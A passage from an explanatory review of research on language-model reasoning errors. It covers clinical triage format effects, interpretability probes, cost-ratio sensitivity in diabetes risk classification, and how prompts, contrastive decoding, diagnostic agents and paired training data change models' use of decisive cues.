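The replication can't fully separate scoring from advice, because the models wrote a new reply in each format. A model that has to choose a letter may choose more urgent care than it would recommend in prose. The evidence also doesn't justify attributing the 52% figure to the format. With the original prompt, the six models recommended the emergency department in all 12 runs of the asthma case that included test results, whereas ChatGPT Health failed to do so in 13 of its 16 replies. Those replies came from a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, according to the study's log. Both studies required a letter, so that requirement can't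 explain the difference.

The asthma case without test results is harder to judge. The six models recommended the emergency department in only 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt. But this version has no carbon dioxide reading, and the physician who audited the replies did not agree that it was clearly an emergency. If the reading is what makes the case an emergency, the models were right to recommend emergency care less often without it. The original study treats both versions as the same emergency, so it counts that sensible response as an error.

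### Inside the model when it picks a letter

In a separate analysis, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the format effect inside three small open models. They gave the models the same 60 cases and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features respond to recognisable subjects, such as medicine.

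The medical features the researchers had selected were active while the models processed each case, but always inactive at the last token before the answer letter. In the two Gemma models, features that responded most strongly to the answer instructions accounted for over 91% of the measurable direct influence on the choice of letter.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell from the internal states whether a case was an emergency. The table gives the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen emergency above a randomly chosen non-emergency, where 0.5 is chance.

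| Model | In the case text | Just before a letter | Just before free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

The urgency signal fades about as much before a free-text answer as before a letter choice, so the fading can't explain why the two formats give different results. Qwen3-8B also chose an acceptable letter in 45 of the 60 cases, although the classifier detected no urgency at that point. The information must have reached the answer in a form, or through a layer, that the classifier missed.

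Fraile Navarro and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. When they switched off or strengthened features linked to the format, at most 2 of the 60 answers changed. They cite similar work by Basu and colleagues, in which four ways of editing a model's internal states did not reliably correct triage errors.

The better answer format also differed between models. Gemma 3 4B scored 17 points higher in free text, while the 12B version scored 10 points higher with letters. With letters, the smaller model often chose "within a few weeks" for patients who needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, partly because of which letter stood for which advice. Shuffling the letter assignments raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 69.8%, nearly its free-text score. An evaluator who tested only the original order would have blamed poor medical judgment for an error that reordering largely removes.

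### When the prompt states the cost of a mistake

How urgently to act depends on the harm from each kind of mistake as well as on the probability of disease. Suppose that missing a case is $r$ times as costly as a false alarm. Treating a patient as high-risk is then worthwhile if the probability of disease exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{1}{1 + r}$$

With $r = 20$, the threshold is about 5%, and with $r = 2$ it is 33%. A patient with a 20% risk therefore belongs in the high-risk group when $r = 20$ but not when $r = 2$. A sentence about how harmful each kind of error is can therefore be a decisive cue, even though it contains no information about the patient.

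Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested whether models use such a sentence. They gave four open models the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of developing diabetes was high or low. The prompts stated 11 cost ratios, from 20:1 to 1:20, in three wordings.

The models' internal states contained the necessary information, but their answers reflected much less of it. One simple classifier could predict from these states which women developed diabetes about as well as standard statistical methods do from the records, and another could tell which mistake the prompt described as worse. A model that takes the severity of mistakes into account should lean further towards "high" as missed cases become worse, and further towards "low" as false alarms do. Only two of the 12 combinations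 of model and wording did both when the worse mistake went from 2 to 20 times as bad as the other.

Those two were the larger models, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, tested with the original wording. Both failed when Liu and colleagues reworded the sentence, for example to describe a missed diagnosis as 20-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert. In most of the failures, a bigger number moved the answer in the same direction whichever mistake it referred to, so the answer depended mostly on the size of the number and not on what it measured.

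Without information about how serious each kind of error would be, all four models leaned towards "high". Llama-3.1-70B identified 93% of the women who developed diabetes but also flagged 53% of those who did not. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 98% and 72%. These rates may suit a cheap screening programme in which missing a case is very serious, but not a clinic where each alert leads to an expensive or risky procedure. A general instruction to be more cautious would make these models worse in such a clinic, even if it helped ChatGPT Health with the asthma patient.

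The four models date from 2024 and answered in a single word without reasoning first, so current systems may do considerably better. The test is still useful because it changes the correct answer without changing any medical fact, which measuring accuracy on patient records can't do.

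## Prompts, decoding methods and training that change the weight of a cue

A remedy for overrides should make a model's choice depend more on the decisive cue, but some remedies only make one answer more likely in every case. Suppose a model's log-odds in favour of driving are +1 when the errand needs the car and −1 when it doesn't. The model then drives 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second, so its selectivity is 0.46. An instruction that adds 2 to both log-odds raises these rates to 95% and 73%, and selectivity falls to 0.22. A test containing only errands that need the car would still show a 22-point gain. An instruction that doubled the original log-odds to +2 and −2 would raise selectivity to 0.76.

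Li and colleagues therefore score a remedy by what it does to both versions of a pair:

$$\Delta S = \Delta p_A - \Delta p_R$$

Many experiments on remedies measure only $\Delta p_A$.

### Stating the goal before answering

Jo raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the car wash question from 0% to 85% with a method that job candidates use to structure their answers. It is called STAR, for Situation, Task, Action, Result. The model has to describe the situation, state what needs to be accomplished, choose an action and give its result, in that order. Jo ran six sets of instructions 20 times each:

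| Instructions | Chose driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and facts about the user | 19 of 20 |
| Role, STAR, facts and further background | 20 of 20 |

One of the facts about the user was that the car was parked in the driveway. The model still recommended walking in 14 of the 20 runs that included those facts but not STAR, so relevant information alone was not enough.

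Jo credits the Task step for the correct answers. In all 17 correct answers under role and STAR, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three wrong ones, it wrote about getting the person there. A sentence about moving the car could well make driving a more likely continuation, but a model that was already likely to answer "drive" might also be more likely to mention the car. Jo could test the explanation by writing the Task line for the model and varying only whether it is about getting the car or the person there.

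A more serious gap in the experiment is that driving was the right answer in every trial, so the results can't show whether STAR made the model work out what the errand required or just made it more likely to recommend driving. Running the same instructions on the gift-card errand would settle which. The sample is also small, and 17 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 64% to 95%.

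STAR did much worse inside a longer set of instructions. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo's follow-up, used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short STAR prompt, the model chose driving in all 20 runs and in all 100 further runs. Jo then added the same four steps to the working prompt, more than 60 lines long, of an interview-coaching tool called InterviewMate. With that prompt, the model chose driving in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

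Jo's explanation is that the long prompt makes the model answer before it reasons, for example through its instruction to lead with specifics. In one reply from a separate trial, the model first wrongly recommended walking, then worked through the STAR steps, noted that the car had to be driven there, and ended by recommending driving.

That reply fits the explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the answer-first instructions, because Jo didn't test the long prompt with only those instructions removed. The long prompt also casts the model as a job candidate and asks for most answers to be 30 to 60 words long, which leaves little room for reasoning. Jo also didn't run Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so the perfect score on the short prompt may be due more to the newer model than to the method.

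### Prompts tested on matched pairs

Li and colleagues tested three related instructions on both versions of all 100 scenarios in CORE-100. One told the model to think step by step. Another told it to list the conditions that must be true to achieve the goal, and the third told it to break the goal into the required steps or resources. Testing each instruction on four models gave 12 comparisons.

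Twelve independent tests at the usual 5% significance level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive. Li and colleagues corrected for this with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11, and so on. The only result that stayed significant was that breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041, with a corrected p-value of 0.038. Six of the 12 estimates were negative.

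The table shows some of the changes in percentage points, including results for a fourth instruction that Li and colleagues kept out of the main 12.

| Model and instruction | Change in $p_A$ | Change in $p_R$ | Change in $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, break down the goal | +3.3 | −0.9 | +4.1 |
| DeepSeek R1, list the conditions | +2.6 | +3.6 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, list the conditions | +0.4 | +4.9 | −4.4 |
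| GPT-OSS-120B, break down the goal | −5.4 | +0.2 | −5.6 |
| DeepSeek R1, imagine a resource missing | −0.3 | +30.8 | −31.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, imagine a resource missing | +0.3 | +7.3 | −7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, imagine a resource missing | −1.0 | −3.6 | +2.6 |

Listing the conditions made DeepSeek R1 slightly better at identifying those that held, which would have looked like a success in a one-sided test. But it also made the model apply more conditions that didn't hold, which cancelled the benefit.

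The fourth instruction, a counterfactual check, told the model to imagine that the most salient resource or place in the prompt was unavailable and to consider whether its answer would still accomplish the goal. Li and colleagues treated it separately because it gives the model a hint about the contrast that the test measures. With the check, DeepSeek R1's over-application rate rose from 12% to about 43%, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Its accuracy hardly changed in cases where the condition held, so this harm would not have shown up in a one-sided test. The check had no clear effect on GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6.

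These results are strong evidence against assuming that a sensible-sounding instruction helps, but weaker evidence that no prompt can help. Li and colleagues tried one wording of each instruction, and some of the intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval for the instruction to list the conditions runs from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.10. DeepSeek R1 reasons at length anyway, so telling it to think step by step adds little. Li and colleagues did not test STAR, though the instruction to break down the goal resembles its Task step.

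#### Why the older benchmark gave a better impression

Instructing models to list the conditions had seemed to help much more on HOB. GPT-5.4 got all ten answers right on 74.8% of the 500 prompts with the instruction and 65.8% without it. Llama 4 Scout's share rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely changed.

Separating the prompts by type changes the picture for Llama:

| Llama 4 Scout, all ten answers right | Without the instruction | With it |
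|---|---|---|
| Condition holds (142 prompts) | 66.9% | 57.0% |
| Condition removed (141 prompts) | 28.4% | 58.2% |

With the instruction, Llama got about 14 fewer prompts right of the kind the instruction was meant to fix, and about 42 more of the other kind. The overall score therefore rose, which made Llama appear better at noticing hidden conditions. The instruction seems instead to have made Llama less cautious, which may be useful but is a different result.

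GPT-5.4's results are harder to explain, because on HOB it improved on both kinds of prompt, by 10.6 and 12.1 points. HOB and CORE-100 differ in answer format, grading and how closely the versions match, and Li and colleagues can't say which of these differences explains the conflicting results. Human graders agreed with HOB's grader less often on prompts without the condition (75% to 87%) than on prompts with it (89% to 97%), so the scores on prompts without it are less reliable.

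### Warnings, worked examples and filters

Another approach is to warn the model that the problem may not be the familiar one. Yan and colleagues told models to read RoR-Bench problems literally, which raised accuracy on altered problems by about 5 points on average and lowered it on ordinary ones by about 3. At those averages, the warning raises overall accuracy only if more than three in eight questions are altered, and the share in ordinary use is surely far lower. But Gemini 2.0 Pro accounts for nearly half of the average loss, so the net effect was much better for most of the other models.

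Yan and colleagues also put worked examples in the prompt. For nine models, the average gains on altered problems were:

| Added to the prompt | Gain |
|---|---|
| One other altered problem with its solution | 3.8 points |
| The original version of the problem with its solution | 5.2 points |
| Five other altered problems with their solutions | 10.3 points |
| The original version and the literal-reading instruction | 12.5 points |

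Even with the last of these, the models scored more than 30 points lower than on the original problems. On problems with no solution, an unsolvable example plus the instruction helped more, raising scores by an average of 27 points. GPT-4.5 rose from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1 only from 3% to 11%.

A model that sees five altered problems in a row can infer what kind of test it is taking. A person who had just seen five trick questions would also read the sixth more carefully, and might find a trick in a question that had none. The reported gains from examples were measured only on altered problems, so we can't tell whether the models became better at telling altered problems from ordinary ones. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

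In Phantom Recall, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told models not to use external knowledge, make assumptions about missing information or add commentary. Accuracy on the 149 altered puzzles rose for all five open models they tried. The smallest gain was 7 puzzles, for LLaMA (30.9% to 35.6%), and the largest was 15, for InternLM (26.8% to 36.9%). Some of the instructions concerned the format of the reply, so part of the gain may come from answers that were easier to score.

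These prohibitions suit a puzzle whose text contains the deciding word, but they could make answers worse when the cue is unstated. To answer the car wash question, the model has to assume that the car is not already at the car wash and use outside knowledge of how car washes work.

Filtering instead removes material before the model answers. In *System 2 Attention* (2023), Weston and Sukhbaatar had a model rewrite the prompt without its irrelevant or opinionated parts, then answer from the rewritten version. This improved results on questions that came with a user's mistaken opinion and on maths problems with irrelevant sentences, where the distractors are fairly easy to recognise. But if the rewrite drops the one clause that matters, the model can't recover it when answering, and the clause most at risk is one that doesn't look connected to the question. In the car wash question, removing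 the distance would help, but a filter would probably keep it because it looks relevant to the choice between walking and driving.

### Contrastive decoding

A prompt can only ask a model to weigh a word more heavily. Contrastive decoding changes the weight directly, by altering how a program picks the next token from the model's probabilities. The two papers on knowledge overshadowing both propose a version. Zhang and colleagues introduced theirs in 2024, and in 2025 Zhang and colleagues revised it under the name CoDA. The revised method works as follows:

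1. Mask a word in the prompt $X$ to produce a second prompt, $X'$.
2. Get the model's probabilities for the next token from both prompts. Keep a shortlist for each, containing the tokens that are at least 1% as probable as the top one.
3. Decide whether the rest of the prompt is overshadowing the masked word. The method adds up how far the word lowers the probability of some shortlisted tokens and compares this with the tokens that reach the shortlist only when the word is present. If these newcomers outweigh the losses, it flags the word. Otherwise it tries another.
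4. Once it has flagged a word, score each token by the difference that the word makes, and pick the highest.

For tokens on both shortlists, the score is

$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X')$$

Newcomers get a slightly different adjustment, because their probability without the word is too low to be a useful comparison.

Take a request for a famous African researcher in machine learning. Qwen's chat model answered Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, as if "African" were absent. Suppose that the method has flagged "African" and that the probabilities are as follows:

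| Invented probabilities | With "African" | Without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 60% | 70% | −0.15 |
| An African researcher | 12% | 2% | +1.79 |

Ordinary decoding picks Bengio because his probability, 60%, is higher, but the contrastive score picks the African researcher, whose probability rose sixfold when the word was present.

#### What the subtraction leaves out

The score is closely related to the weights $a$ and $b$ that a model gives to base rates and evidence. The log-odds between two answers without the word are the prior, and the log-odds with it are the prior plus the word's log likelihood ratio. Subtracting the first from the second cancels the prior and leaves only the log likelihood ratio. CoDA's final step therefore neglects base rates completely for any flagged word, setting $a$ to 0 and $b$ to 1.

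This is harmless if the word rules out the default, but if the method flags an irrelevant word by mistake, it can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 70% with the word and 72% without it, and a wrong answer has 10% with the word and 9% without it. The scores are −0.03 and +0.11, so the method picks the wrong answer even though the word raised its probability by only one percentage point.

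A gentler formula would keep the model's original preference and add a multiple of the difference:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid X) + \lambda\,[\log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X')]$$

This corresponds to $a = 1$ and $b = 1 + \lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, it gets both invented cases right. The African researcher is ahead of Bengio by 0.34 in the first, and the correct answer stays ahead by 1.81 despite the irrelevant word in the second. No single value of $\lambda$ will suit every prompt, but with this formula a stronger default takes more evidence to overturn.

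CoDA needs an accurate detection step to avoid such mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' 2024 detector, which tried to predict from the prompt whether the error would occur, had F1 scores between 42% and 84%, depending on the model and task. On questions about dates, places and gender, many of the scores were between 45% and 65%. A detector with scores this low would miss many overshadowed words and raise many false alarms.

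#### Measured gains

In the 2024 experiments, the method reduced the rate of overshadowing errors by 11% to 39% in relative terms. For Llama-2-7B on event dates at a ratio of 100 to 1, the rate fell from 70.5% to 52.4%. Repeating the overlooked condition in the prompt lowered the same 70.5% rate to 64.5%, but raised others.

The 2025 experiments measured how often the output exactly matched the correct answer:

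| Test | Model | Ordinary decoding | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event dates learned in fine-tuning | Llama-2-7B | 41.4% | 65.0% |
| Associations between random tokens | Mistral-7B | 21.6% | 49.5% |
| Proverbs with a required new ending | Llama-2-7B | 28.8% | 41.9% |
| Passages with a changed fact | Llama-2-7B | 8.5% | 26.8% |

Each of the bottom three rows shows the largest gain on its benchmark. Zhang and colleagues quote these gains in the abstract, but others were as small as 5.5 points. CoDA beat every alternative they tried, including step-by-step reasoning, which slightly lowered accuracy on event dates. But both models were small and are now old. Even with CoDA, Llama followed the changed passage only about a quarter of the time.

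The benefit also shrinks as overshadowing gets stronger. On random-token associations, the 2024 method cut Llama-2-7B's error rate by 32% at a ratio of 10 to 1 but by only 14% at 100 to 1. This makes sense, since a method that amplifies a word's effect can only work if the word already has some effect.

The main tests of CoDA use only prompts where the condition it amplifies matters to the answer. Base-rate neglect would show up in prompts where the flagged word should have no effect. A simple test would be to replace the decisive adjective with an irrelevant one and count how often CoDA turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

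The approach also requires another run of the model for each masked word, and an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot can't alter its decoding. Unstated conditions are even harder to handle because there is no word to mask. The car wash question, for example, has no word for the car's location. Masking the distance moved all seven of Li and colleagues' models towards driving, so amplifying the effect of the distance would strengthen the wrong answer. Amplifying the goal would have uncertain results, since changing it had small and inconsistent effects. Using the method requires knowing which word deserves more weight, just as editing attention heads requires knowing which heads to strengthen.

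### A diagnostic procedure with a memory

Some remedies have the model follow a fixed procedure instead of answering in one step. Chen and colleagues built one such procedure, ECR-Agent, for the paired cases in MedEinst and modelled it on evidence-based medicine. It is meant to keep a first impression from determining which findings get attention.

The agent first makes two separate passes over the case. In one, it lists the most likely diagnoses, as a doctor might by intuition. In the other, it summarises the case without reference to any diagnosis and marks each finding as present, absent or not mentioned. It then links the findings to the candidate diagnoses in a graph.

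Next, it looks for evidence that separates the candidates. It searches PubMed, a database of medical papers, and OpenTargets, a database of links between diseases and drug targets. Qwen3-32B labels each piece of evidence, for example as supporting a disease or ruling it out. This step is meant to prevent the error of mentioning the key finding without using it.

The agent then works backwards from each candidate diagnosis to the findings the patient should have if it were right. If an expected finding is missing from the graph, the agent rereads the case. If it still can't find the finding, it lowers the diagnosis's score. Finally, it adds up the evidence, retrieves similar past cases and names a disease.

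For the 22-year-old smoker with sudden chest pain, this procedure should highlight his past blood clot, which makes a clot in the lung more likely. It should also show that he hasn't had a collapsed lung himself, even though his family history suggests one.

The penalty for a missing finding has to be proportionate to how much its absence lowers the odds of the diagnosis. In the earlier example of a serious disease, the sign appears in 60% of serious cases and 0.1% of benign ones. Its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.400 / 0.999, or about 0.4, which is mild evidence against the disease. If the account doesn't mention the sign, perhaps because nobody asked, the evidence is weaker still. An agent that treats unmentioned findings as absent, or applies the same penalty to every missing finding, will reject correct diagnoses in patients with short histories.

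Chen and colleagues report that the agent outperformed the systems they compared it with, but before the test it had worked through cases from a training set of 10,689 pairs, built from the same source data as the test and covering the same kinds of disease. When it got a case wrong, GPT-5 gave it feedback for up to three rounds. The agent stored the successful reasoning for later retrieval and merged what it had learned into a graph for each disease. A plain model has none of this preparation, so comparing the two can't isolate the benefit of the procedure. A fairer comparison would be with the same model, given the same training cases and searches but no fixed steps.

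The training also makes it hard to predict how the agent would do elsewhere, because an agent that has seen thousands of pairs may have learned which findings the benchmark tends to swap. The share of pairs in which the agent gets both versions right would measure the training's benefit better than the trap rate, which falls even if the agent merely shifts towards less obvious answers.

### Training on cases that differ in the cue

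Prompts and decoding methods work around a default the model learned in training, while changing the training data should reduce the default itself. In the overshadowing experiments, Phi-2's error rate on event dates was about half as high when the imbalance was a tenth as large, which gives a rough idea of the benefit.

It is hard to know which examples to add. In ordinary classification, an engineer can count the examples in each category and give more weight to the rare categories. Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that this doesn't work for text generation, because someone would have to list every condition that might overshadow another. They therefore turned to decoding.

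Paired examples partly address this. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews with as few edits as possible. Classifiers trained on only the original or only the edited reviews did badly on the other set, but those trained on both did well on both. When the rest of a pair stays the same, only the edited words predict the answer.

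The same logic applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good answers and adjusts the model to make them more likely. The choice of reward determines whether the model learns the condition or just learns caution. Consider two invented models, one that always drives and one with $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_R = 0.1$ that answers the two versions independently:

| Reward given for | Always drives | Usually follows the condition |
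|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the condition holds | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Right answers to either version | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Pairs with both versions right | 0.00 | 0.81 |

Training with the first reward would favour the model that ignores the condition. MedEinst's training pairs could support either of the other two rewards, although Chen and colleagues used them to fill the agent's memory rather than to change a model's weights.

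Yan and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning would easily fix the errors in RoR-Bench. They gave each model five attempts at every altered problem and counted it as solved if any was right, but scores were still much lower than on the original problems. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen an answer that the model sometimes produces, so a model that never finds the right one gets no useful signal.

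This worry is reasonable, but it isn't based on a training experiment, and five attempts are few. A model that is right 5% of the time has a 23% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 96% chance in 64. Later models also do much better on other altered puzzles, so something in their development must have helped, though the scores don't show what.

Training on some cues may not help with others. Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that edited examples taught models to use the features that the editors had changed, but could keep the models from learning other features that were just as valid. In a related failure, Dahiya and Blondin's small models did worse on unfamiliar names when exceptions made up 30% of the training text than when they made up 5%, apparently because more practice encouraged the models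 to memorise particular names.

A developer could use CORE-100's five families of everyday conditions to check directly what a model learns from training. They could train it on new pairs about capability, validity, scope and procedure, then test it on the presence scenarios, where models miss the most conditions. If $p_A$ rose and $p_R$ did not, the model would have learned to work out what an action requires, whereas a rise in both would mean it had learned to prefer the cautious answer.
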